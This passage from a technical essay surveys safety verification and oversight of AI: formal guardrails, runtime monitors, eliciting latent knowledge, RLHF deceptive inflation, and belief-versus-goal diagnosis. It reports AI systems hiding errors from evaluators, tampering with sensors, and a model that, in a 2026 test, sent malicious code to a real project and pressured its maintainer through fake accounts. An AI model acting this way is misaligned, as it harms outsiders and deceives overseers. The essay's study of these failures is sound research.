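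A longer list of theories is less likely to omit the true one, but it makes the guardrail more cautious. With a million equally weighted theories, a 95% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below 0.00000005. In the example with three theories, an $\alpha$ that small would raise the number of crossings without a fall needed for approval from 215 to about 880.

Bengio and colleagues measured how much reward is lost to caution in a simulated game with ten levers, where too high a payout causes an explosion and ends the game. The true theory was always one of 1,024 equally weighted possibilities, so the experiment did not test what happens when the true theory is missing. With a small $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With an $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it did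 about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average. By the formula, a 95% guarantee in this game requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, so a setting with that guarantee is probably too cautious to be of much use.

Two theories can also agree on all the data so far and disagree about harm. Suppose one theory's harm variable records whether harm has occurred, and the other's records whether the sensors have reported harm. The theories make the same predictions until the sensors fail or someone tampers with them, and a guardrail with a small enough $\alpha$ will probably keep both until then. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block an action that would tamper with the sensors.

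The method is not yet practical. Exact Bayesian updating over a rich list of theories takes too much computation, so Bengio and colleagues expect a neural network to estimate each theory's weight. They leave open how to correct for the network's errors and how to stop an agent from learning which actions are more dangerous than estimated.

### Does a proof only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that guaranteed safe AI shifts the problem without solving it. Someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong, and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. He also doubts that anyone can prove much about a neural network with billions of parameters. He wants formal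 verification as one method among several, but thinks its advocates often claim too much.

His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, that DNA synthesisers should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material already in the human body does, so nobody could write the world model the proof needs. The proof would also need an accurate description of the particular machine, including any defects or tampering.

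The objection is weaker when the requirement is narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the pathogens are on a list, the verifier needs a model of the machine but very little biology. However, a dangerous sequence that is not on the list will pass. They also describe an agent that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a limit. The objection still applies to this agent, because the model would have to relate molecular structure to disease in general.

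Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the worry that the world is too complex to model. They say that every safety method relies on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. That is true, but an explicit belief can be as false as an unstated one. They also argue that an AI system can seriously endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This shows at most that the dangerous system could have such a model, and the verifier might not have it or might be unable to check it.

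A better reply is that a coarse model can be sound, as the model of the wet bridge was. The verifier then only needs to be right about the limits of what can happen. A monitor can check some of those limits while the agent works and hand control to a backup system if one is exceeded.

Monitoring works best for assumptions that a sensor can check before any harm occurs. The robot can check that the planks are dry before it sets out, but even a well-chosen betting monitor usually needs two falls to reject the assumption that the chance of a fall on dry planks is at most 0.001. The robot also needs something safe to do when an alarm sounds. If rain begins when it is halfway across, stopping and continuing may both be dangerous.

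Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state. In their example of an autonomous car, the backup has a smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. They also suggest certificates that expire, so the system must pass verification again or shut down safely.

### A move towards software

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the proposal came out, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI on this approach. The programme's director, Nora Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that its original plan, published in early 2024, was to demonstrate the economic value of frontier AI in business- and safety-critical work. In 2025, ARIA invited teams to bid to develop the machine learning for this between the start of 2026 and the end of 2027.

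The agency stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. According to an interview published that November (ARIA, 2025), the programme would probably have chosen no team, because it now expected new AI models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. In May 2026, ARIA revised the plan again to focus on mathematical tools for assurance and their use in cybersecurity.

Software is easier to model than biology because people wrote it and can read it. The change of direction therefore avoids some of the hardest modelling problems that Hatfield-Dodds describes. But a verified program still depends on networks, operating systems and users, and the verifier's model of those can be wrong.

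### What went wrong in verified software

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers that exchange messages, and each has a machine-checked proof. Code review and testing revealed 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

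None of the bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although the researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. Even mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs, so the proofs had evidently prevented them here.

Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the thin layer of code between the verified program and the operating system or network. In each case, that layer behaved differently from what the proof assumed. Chapar's algorithms, for example, required a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. When a message arrived twice, the server applied the old update again and could overwrite a newer one. Verdi's server was written as though each user request would arrive whole, and it crashed when only part of one arrived.

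Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could make the tools accept incorrect programs. The last two bugs were in the specifications. The known bugs in the CompCert compiler followed a similar pattern. Fonseca and colleagues studied only three research prototypes and concentrated on the source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults elsewhere.

Fonseca and colleagues' results also suggest that engineers can use ordinary testing to check the assumptions behind a proof. The code where verified and unverified parts meet was usually only a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of what the proofs relied on. They built a set of tests for this code that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

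### Assumptions that nobody states

To test or monitor an assumption, an engineer has to know about it. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, define an assumption as the link between a guarantee about a model and a guarantee about a real machine:

$$(\text{the model is safe}) \wedge (\text{the assumptions hold}) \Rightarrow (\text{the machine is safe}).$$

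A review of 104 papers on software-controlled machines, published between 2014 and 2024, collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. It classified 53.8% of the assumptions as concerning the model, such as its mathematical form or how well it fits the machine, and only 8.5% as concerning sensing and perception. Safety was the most common guarantee, but papers often claimed it without stating how accurate the sensors had to be. Assumptions about neural networks were also rare, even though these machines now commonly use such networks.

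If a safety proof assumes perfect sensing without stating it, nobody knows what to monitor. One paper in the survey does better by stating that its proof holds only if at most $k$ of any $m$ consecutive measurements go missing, which a monitor can easily check by counting the missing measurements.

### A proof and a monitor for a driving controller

Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, combined a proof with a check of its assumptions. Ishii studied the part of Autoware, an open-source software package for autonomous cars, that steers the car along a series of target points. This controller was too complicated to verify directly, so Ishii used a simpler model in which the car may take any curve and acceleration within stated limits. The model covers whatever the real controller does, as long as the controller stays within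 those limits.

Ishii used a proof assistant to prove that the car in the model stays inside a narrow band around the arc to its target and has the right speed if it arrives. A second proof shows that the car can reach the target, but not that every permitted choice of controls will take it there. The monitor checks at each step whether the real controller has stayed within the limits.

Ishii ran the software on simulated routes through the Shinjuku district of Tokyo and divided the recordings into stretches, each leading to one target point. The table gives the results for a tolerance of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

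| Outcome | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions outside the assumptions | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| All assumptions held, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All assumptions held, target missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An assumption failed on the way, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| An assumption failed on the way, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

At every tolerance Ishii tried, the car never missed a target while all the assumptions held. At the tolerance in the table, the car usually missed when an assumption failed on the way, so few alarms would have been false. But the proof did not apply to 16% of the stretches in the simple simulator or to 23% in the detailed one. With a stricter tolerance of 0.05 m in position, these figures rose to 36% and 56%.

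The monitor checked recordings after the drives, and no backup controller took over when an assumption failed. The table leaves out routes that produced no recording because planning or control had failed. The monitor relies on the software's estimate of the car's position and would probably miss an error in it. The proof covers only how well the car follows its path, so a car could satisfy every assumption and reach every target point even if another part of the software had planned a path through a pedestrian.

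## Overseers who know less than the agent

The proofs in the previous section require a verifier who can write down an adequate model of the agent's surroundings, but a human overseer's model may be much poorer than the agent's. Suppose the robot has learned how each plank carries weight, while its owner thinks of the bridge as either open or closed and watches it through one camera. The owner can ask the robot for the missing information, but has to train it to answer from the robot's own model and can grade its answers only by looking at the camera.

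### Two models and one camera

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano illustrated this difficulty with two models of the same world. The human's model has a set of possible histories, a probability for each, and a function for what the cameras would show in each one. The AI's model has the same parts but a different set of histories. Both models predict the same observations, such as videos. The human's histories may contain trees and cats, while the AI's may contain the moving parts of objects, or plants sorted by an unfamiliar scheme.

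Questions in ordinary language have a meaning only in the human's model. The AI therefore needs a map $c$ from $S'$ to $S$ that translates its states into human ones. Let $P_A$ and $P_V$ now stand for the two models' probabilities over whole histories. After observations $\omega$, the intended answer to a question $q$ and the answer that an unaided human would give are

$$\text{Answer}\big(q,\, c(P_A(s' \mid \omega))\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{Answer}\big(q,\, P_V(s \mid \omega)\big).$$

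In Christiano's example, someone has hacked a camera so that it shows a cat in an empty room. Suppose that in the human's model, the room contains a cat half the time, and the camera is hacked once in 10,000 times and then always shows a cat. A perfect reasoner using this model would be 99.99% sure of the cat after watching the video. The AI may be able to detect the hack, perhaps because a faint flicker that is just noise in the human's model is typical of a looped recording in the AI's model. The map $c$ translates the AI's state into "no cat, hacked camera". That state also exists in the human's model, so the human would understand the answer but would never infer it from the video.

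### Why the AI may learn to answer like the human

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider an AI that predicts what cameras will show and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted videos look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, and the problem is to get the AI to report what it knows when that happens. The AI could answer questions as a "direct translator", which reports what is in the AI's own model, or as a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers while the cameras work, but if a hacked camera fools the person who grades the answers, that person marks the direct translator wrong.

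Christiano worried that training could produce the simulator even if the graders made no mistakes, because training tends to favour the simpler of two rules that fit the data. The translator needs $c$, which may be long and complicated. The simulator instead needs a copy of the human's model, and the AI can work out much of that from the fact that both models describe the same world. He thought the simulator could well be simpler, though he admitted the argument was shaky. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the 2021 work, calls learning the map between the two models the core difficulty.

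Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove part of this formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world ($P^*$), and honest if it is the one that the agent's own model ($P_A$) makes most probable. An honest robot with a wrong model will therefore give false answers. Their first theorem shows that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that the agent can learn, any agent that earns as much reward as possible in all conditions will reproduce the evaluator's judgment, including the mistakes.

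The second theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. For example, an engineer might correctly label thousands of simple programs and then miss a subtle flaw in a harder one. An AI trained on those labels may have learned either to detect flaws or to predict the engineer's verdict, and it would score perfectly in training either way. A training method that doesn't favor one equally capable agent over another may produce either.

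This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out only certainty, and only for methods that don't favor some rules over others, whereas real training does. This brings back Christiano's question of which rule is simpler. The result also doesn't rule out methods that reward something inside the network. But the simulator is a danger even though Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers share the same variables, so that no translation between concepts is needed.

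### Whether mismatched concepts do harm by themselves

Christiano also asked whether an AI could do harm through things for which people have no concept. In his example, the AI's plan involves tiny machines that $c$ drops. To people, the machines' effects look like noise, as an infection would to someone who had never heard of bacteria. He had expected this to be a severe problem but changed his mind, because machines that harm people must eventually affect something in people's own model, such as whether they are ill or still in control, and people can ask about that.

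The machines might cause harm slowly, for example by biasing events in people's brains so that, decades later, people decide to make as many paperclips as possible. An AI that forecasts only a few weeks ahead would have nothing alarming to report. Christiano replies that an AI that causes this deliberately must reason about the distant result, and people can ask for the conclusion of that reasoning without understanding the machines. If computers built from the machines do the reasoning, the AI must still have a basis for predicting what those computers will do. His conclusion is tentative, and it assumes that people's own AI systems can otherwise compete with the one causing the harm.

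The argument seems right, within limits. Suppose the robot's model predicts that vibration from its wheels will crack the bridge's rivets, and the owner has never heard of metal fatigue. The owner can still ask whether the bridge will be standing next year. If neither of them foresees the collapse, the robot's model is wrong too, and better translation would not help.

Corrupted observations remove this protection. If the robot answers as a human simulator, the owner learns only what someone watching the camera next year would believe, and a looped recording would show a standing bridge even after a collapse. The owner would not be told of the collapse, despite being able to understand it. Christiano adds that faked sensors can show more safety than any real precaution could achieve, so a search for the plan that looks safest may lead to faking them. He concluded that the problem to solve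 was corrupted observations, and probably not alien concepts.

### Rewarding what looks good

The same thing can happen when nobody asks the AI any questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of an AI's attempts at a task, a program infers from their choices what they value, and the AI is trained to produce more of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the evaluators see only part of each attempt but the standard method assumes they see everything.

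Let $G$ be the true value of an attempt and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value that the evaluator expects, given what they saw and what they believe about the rest. The evaluator's errors are

$$E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}}).$$

$J$, $J_{\text{obs}}$, $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ are the averages of $G$, $G_{\text{obs}}$, $E^+$ and $E^-$ over everything a policy does. With unlimited comparisons, and if each state always produces the same observation, RLHF selects the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. Compared with the policy that has the highest $J$, a policy shows "deceptive inflation" if its $\bar E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher. It shows "overjustification" if its $\bar E^-$ and $J$ are both lower, so it sacrifices real value to avoid being underrated. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

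Lang and colleagues proved that when RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, that policy must show at least one of the two. The reason is short. From the definitions,

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar E^+ - \bar E^-.$$

The chosen policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so it must also have a higher $\bar E^+$ or a lower $\bar E^-$.

In the paper's main example, an AI has installed a graphics driver, worth 1, and may try to install a second program. Success brings the total to 11 and failure brings it to −4. The AI can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure brings the total to −5. (The paper doesn't specify the penalty for hiding a failure, but a penalty of 1 reproduces its reported errors.) The evaluator reads only the log. If the log mentions only the driver, the AI either stopped there or hid a failure. An evaluator who assigns probability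 $h$ to a hidden failure values that log at $1 - 6h$.

| Choice | True value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value, $h = 0.5$ | True value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, $h = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install, log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install, hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When an installation has an even chance of success and the evaluator is moderately suspicious, RLHF teaches the AI to hide errors. The result is deceptive inflation, with the evaluator overrating this policy by 1.5 on average. When success is unlikely and the evaluator is very suspicious, the AI should stop, but the evaluator judges a silent log harshly. This leads to overjustification, in which the AI attempts an installation that will probably fail and reports any failure.

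More suspicion fixes the first problem, because the AI no longer benefits from hiding errors once $h$ exceeds 5/6, but it doesn't fix the second. When the chance of success is 10%, the AI hides errors if $h$ is below 5/6 and makes the pointless attempt if $h$ is above it, so no level of suspicion leads it to stop.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If the trainer knew what the evaluator believed on seeing each log, the training program could interpret the feedback correctly. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators in four versions of their examples. The method that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three versions, and the standard method found it in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback there did not fully determine the evaluator's values. In the failed case, a successful installation produced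 the same log whether or not the AI had been set to hide errors, so the training program could learn only an average value for the two outcomes.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace beliefs about entire histories with beliefs about a few features that the evaluator cares about. They describe a 2017 experiment in which evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved because the hand seemed to have grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A program that accounted for this mistake could infer that the evaluators value grasping, and reward actual grasping.

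In one of their examples, an evaluator values working code at 2 and a security hole at −10, but rates a working program at 2 because they missed its hole. A system that knows from other programs what working code is worth, and assumes the evaluator saw everything, will conclude that holes are harmless. A system that models the evaluator's beliefs will learn nothing about holes from this rating. If the evaluator then notices a hole in another working program and rates that program −8, the second system can infer that a hole is worth −10 and apply that value to holes the evaluator would miss.

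Lang and Forré prove that such inference succeeds if the features the evaluator perceives in the rated examples can be combined, with suitable weights, to give the true features of anything the agent might do. The calculation requires a list of the features that matter to the evaluator, the strength with which the evaluator perceives each one in every example, and each feature's true strength in everything the agent might do. The last requirement means that somebody has to know where the undetected holes are, so the method depends on much of the knowledge that the overseer lacks.

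They relax this by allowing a richer set of features that includes the evaluator's, provided a linear translation connects the two sets and also fits the evaluator's beliefs. The richer set may need more feedback before it gives a unique answer. They suggest taking the richer set from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they have not tried this.

A cruder version, which only describes the evaluator to the AI, has had some success. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained a small language model to judge whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. The reward for agreeing with a wrong answer varied with that suggestibility, and on average it was as large as the reward for correcting one. When told after training that the evaluator could not be swayed at all, a level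 not used in training, the model agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after the same training without descriptions, and its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. But three of the nine runs failed to learn the connection between the description and the reward. The experiment also guaranteed that the descriptions were correct, whereas a real trainer may not know where the evaluators go wrong.

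### Attempts to elicit what language models know

Several groups have tested elicitation on models that conceal something the researchers already know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they knew it. The fact was a secret word, an encoded instruction, or the user's gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret using various tools. The most effective tools were simple, such as starting the model's reply with "My secret is:" and letting it continue. Tools that read the network's activations also helped, but less.

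In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics, so the researchers did not need to implant secrets. The test had 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts. Over ten answers to each question, one Qwen3 model revealed 26% of the facts. After further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, it revealed 73%. The extra facts must have been in the model already, since the new training data did not contain them. The models were also good at spotting their own falsehoods when the researchers presented those falsehoods as another model's work. None of the techniques tested removed every falsehood.

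These results are encouraging for concealed knowledge, but the researchers could check every answer, the concepts were ordinary human ones, and the questions were chosen from those the models sometimes answered truthfully. An overseer who knows less than the agent has no answer key, so some methods work without one. They look for true-or-false labels that are consistent with each other and that the model can easily predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a 2025 paper, reports that labels found this way can match or beat human supervision on a variety of tasks.

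However, consistency is a weak guide to truth, because a mistaken person's beliefs can also be consistent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a related method that takes less compute, alongside several others. They gave Llama models pairs of solutions to maths problems and added a remark that some character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were accurate, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

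Somebody's beliefs thus seem to be among the patterns these methods find most easily, and a human simulator would also report somebody's beliefs. The methods' confidence was about as high on questions of political values, which have no factual answer, as on the maths problems. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can happen without any visible sign. They could measure the errors because they had the correct labels, which an overseer who needs these methods lacks.

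### Noticing that something is missing

Even a poor model's errors can reveal that it is incomplete. Friedl and colleagues mention the discovery of Neptune, which is too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers found that Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit and worked out where an unseen planet would have to be. In September 1846, Johann Galle used a telescope to find Neptune about one degree from the predicted position. Astronomers could infer the missing planet because their model's errors had a pattern and the rest of the model was good enough for them to work out the cause.

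In the case of the tiny machines, Christiano similarly suggests that if events that people model as random keep favouring paperclips, people can tell that their model omits something, even if they don't know what. Suppose the model treats each event as a fair coin toss, but 55% of them favour paperclips. The betting monitor described earlier would need about 600 events to raise an alarm if the bettor knew which way to bet. An overseer with no reason to think of paperclips would have to test for many other patterns too, so they would need more data.

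A faked picture that always matches the human's predictions leaves no such errors, but it may still be fragile. Christiano observes that the state with a real cat is close to others in which the cat sits somewhere else, while the state with a hacked camera is close to others in which the hack is visible. An overseer could therefore turn the camera slightly, or ask what it would show if turned. A tiny change in the hack would make a human simulator's reports jump from "cat" to "hacked camera", even though the room itself had barely changed. Christiano hoped to train against such jumps but could not find a way to define small changes inside the AI's model without relying on the human's interpretation of the video.

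More sensors would make deception harder, but if the AI has to design them, the overseer also has to trust its account of what their readings mean. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking inside the predictor instead. Its example is a diamond in a vault full of cameras. The method would identify why the predictor normally predicts that the diamond will appear on camera, and raise an alarm when it makes that prediction for a different reason, which the overseer would not need to understand. But the different reason may be harmless, such as a new lamp in the vault. And if someone had already tampered with the cameras during the period used to define "normal", the method would treat the fake images as normal.

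## Finding out which model is at fault

When something goes wrong, the owner can start deciding what to repair by looking at what each model predicted. Suppose the robot makes 100 crossings with the verifier's approval and falls three times. If a model predicts a fall with probability 0.02 per crossing, the probability of three or more falls is 32%, so the result is not very surprising. If a model predicts a fall with probability 0.001, the probability of three or more is about 0.015%.

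| Agent's model | Verifier's model | What three falls suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | Neither model is to blame. The agent's goal may make falls too cheap, and the verifier used a loose requirement or reasoned badly. |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | The agent's model is wrong. The verifier should have refused, so its requirement or reasoning needs checking too. |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | The verifier's model is wrong. The agent expected falls and crossed anyway, so its goal needs checking too. |
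| 0.001 | 0.001 | Both models are wrong, perhaps because they came from the same records. |

A single fall would be much weaker evidence, because even the model that puts the risk at 0.001 per crossing gives a 9.5% chance of at least one fall in 100 crossings. The owner also needs to know what both models predicted before the accident. If the agent has no readable probabilities, the owner has to infer them from its choices. A plank may also have come loose last week, in which case both models were right when they were made but are wrong now. Control engineers can often isolate such a fault because they have a separate model for each part that might fail, but the owner of a bridge rarely has such models.

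### Scoring two models on the same crossings

Henzinger and colleagues built a "differential" version of their monitor to compare two models while a system runs. It works like the original, except that it scores both models on each outcome and averages the difference between their scores. Once the confidence interval for that average lies entirely above or below zero, the monitor reports which model is better.

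Suppose the agent's model assigns a fall a probability of 0.02 and the verifier's model assigns it 0.001. The penalty for a fall is only 10, so the robot asks to cross the bridge and the verifier approves. If the penalty were 100, the robot would take the road, and there would be no crossings to score. The Brier scores, where lower is better, are as follows.

| Outcome | Agent's model | Verifier's model | Difference |
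|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 1.9208 | 1.9960 | −0.0752 |
| Safe crossing | 0.0008 | 0.000002 | +0.0008 |

One fall counts for the agent's model about as much as 94 safe crossings count for the verifier's. If the true chance of a fall is $p$, the expected difference per crossing is

$$2(0.02-p)^2 - 2(0.001-p)^2 = 0.000798 - 0.076\,p.$$

The agent's model therefore scores better when $p$ is above 0.0105, the midpoint between the two figures. If $p$ is 0.02, its average advantage is 0.0007.

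That is a tiny advantage on a scale from 0 to 2. By the published formula, with a 5% error probability, the monitor would typically need about 90,000 crossings to identify the better model. The formula allows for score differences of up to 2 in either direction, but these two models' scores never differ by more than 0.08. If the owner rescales the scores to this narrower range, about 5,400 crossings are enough. With the same two figures, the betting monitor described earlier needed only about 110 crossings to reject 0.001 when the bettor suspected 0.02, but it tests whether the verifier's model is right, not which of the two models is better.

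The differential monitor reaches a decision much faster when the models differ more. Henzinger and colleagues tried it on eight standard test systems, with models they deliberately corrupted. When they inverted the probabilities, so that likely moves became unlikely, the monitor ranked the corrupted model below every reference model within about 30 to 80 observations. When they only added random noise, most decisions took between 60 and 600 observations, and a few comparisons were still undecided after 1,000.

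In four of the eight systems, the monitor correctly rated the noisy model as better than a blind guess among all possible states but worse than the true probabilities. An owner who compared the model only with the blind guess would have missed the second result, and outside an experiment nobody has the true probabilities to compare with.

The same thing can happen on the bridge. If the true chance of a fall is 0.005, the verifier's model wins because 0.005 is below the midpoint. But the chance of at least one fall in 100 crossings is then 39%, so the model has produced a false certificate. If the true chance is 0.15, the agent's model wins, but it has also failed, because the bridge is then worth $1 - 10 \times 0.15 = -0.5$ to the robot, which would have chosen the road if it had known.

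Which model scores better can depend on the scoring rule. If the true chance is 0.008, the verifier's estimate of 0.001 does better under the Brier score, while the agent's 0.02 does better under the logarithmic score, which the betting monitor uses. The logarithmic score seems the better rule for accidents because it heavily penalises assigning a very low probability to an event that then happens. Henzinger and colleagues' method can't use the logarithmic score directly, because the method requires a score with fixed limits.

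The owner has to test the better model on its own to find out whether it is good enough. Kurečka and colleagues make this distinction in noting that Henzinger's monitors estimate an average score rather than test whether a model is consistent with its environment.

### A false belief or a bad goal

Suppose the verifier's model is right and the robot keeps asking to cross a bridge it should avoid. As in the original bridge example, the robot may put the chance of a fall at 0.001 and the loss from a fall at 100, or it may put the chance at 0.02 and the loss at 10. The owner should correct the robot's model in the first case and its goal in the second, but the robot makes the same requests in both.

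Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that the problem is much more general. They divide an agent into a reward function, which is what it wants, and a planner, which turns that into actions. The planner contains all the agent's biases and mistakes, so false beliefs belong there too. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

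Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out such a contrived planner. "The robot wants nothing and always takes the bridge" is about as short as an explanation can be, and so is "the robot wants to take the bridge". A sensible explanation, that the robot wants to deliver parcels but misjudges the planks, is longer. It is also about as long as the opposite explanation, that the robot wants to lose parcels but plans so badly that it usually delivers them. These results depend on the language used to measure length, and they fail if that language is peculiar enough. More observation wouldn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. The observer needs some further assumption about what the agent wants or how it plans.

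Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about how a machine might learn human preferences, as did Steinhardt and Evans. One example Steinhardt and Evans give is a person who takes a drug widely known not to work. The person may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects.

Accurate predictions don't show that an explanation is right, either. In another of their examples, a person does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A program that models the person as enjoying boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A program that models the goal correctly but gets the details slightly wrong may predict less accurately.

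### Correcting the belief

An owner who can talk to the robot can test it better by correcting its belief and seeing whether its behaviour changes than by watching it. If the behaviour stays the same, the old belief was not the reason for it. In the bridge example, a robot that loses 100 if it falls switches to the road after the correction, but one that loses 10 does not.

The owner can also measure the robot's goal by raising the stated chance of a fall until the robot switches to the road, provided the robot accepts each figure it is given. A switch at 0.1 implies that its penalty for a fall is 10, and a switch at 0.01 implies a penalty of 100. This is the reverse of recovering a belief by varying the penalty.

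Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here too, since an agent's response to a correction is also behaviour. The test has to assume that the correction changed only the belief and that the agent plans sensibly from what it believes. If the robot ignores the new figure, staying on the bridge is not evidence about its goal. The robot might also take the figure as an order to keep off, in which case moving to the road would not show what it believed earlier. The owner can check part of this by asking the robot separately what it now believes, although it may act on a different belief from the one it reports.

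### The July 2026 test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a hacking exercise in which models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The model had described its targets as simulated characters, so a false belief was the obvious explanation.

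At the institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested that explanation by correcting the model's belief (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. They let the model continue from each version in a sealed simulation, and separately asked it about the situation.

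With about four facts added, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. Its behaviour did not change. With all 16, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it went on in only 3 of 25 runs. An order thus achieved what 16 facts had not, which is hard to explain if the model was merely missing information. (The order came on top of the facts, so its effect alone is unknown.)

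Other results also count against an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers' projects also contain. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic. The researchers found no clearly bad argument that the maintainer was real, although mere carelessness would presumably produce errors in both directions. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it didn't, it usually cited a practical obstacle rather than the harm.

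However, this does not establish that the model knew the truth and disregarded it. When the researchers asked about the maintainer after each step, Mythos 5 called him simulated more often as the work went on, even with all 16 facts in its summary, so the correction may have lost its effect. The replays really were simulated, and a model that recognized this could have attacked knowing that nobody would be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues think this had little effect on their main results for Mythos 5, which seldom wrote that its tools were returning invented results. They also acknowledge that they can't verify what a model writes about its own beliefs.

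Their own explanation is "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task acceptably. They suspect that training rewarded this habit, but the evidence is indirect. If they are right, the false belief and the bad goal are both at fault, because the goal helped to produce the belief. Correcting only the belief would leave the goal in place, where it could produce more false beliefs.

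The diagnosis is less clear for other models. Six of the seven in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, often attacked after seeing facts that led them to say an attack would harm real people. But when the question was whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly acted differently from how they answered. For the other three of the six, a mistaken belief is still a reasonable partial explanation.

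### What the evaluators had assumed

In the earlier incidents at Anthropic, the testers wrongly believed that the test had no internet connection. AISI's testers had deliberately switched the connection on, so they described the network correctly, but they misjudged what the agent would do with it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that they allowed internet access so that models could download tools, and did not expect a model to use it against real people. They had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. They also did not tell the models to leave outsiders alone, because they had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training.

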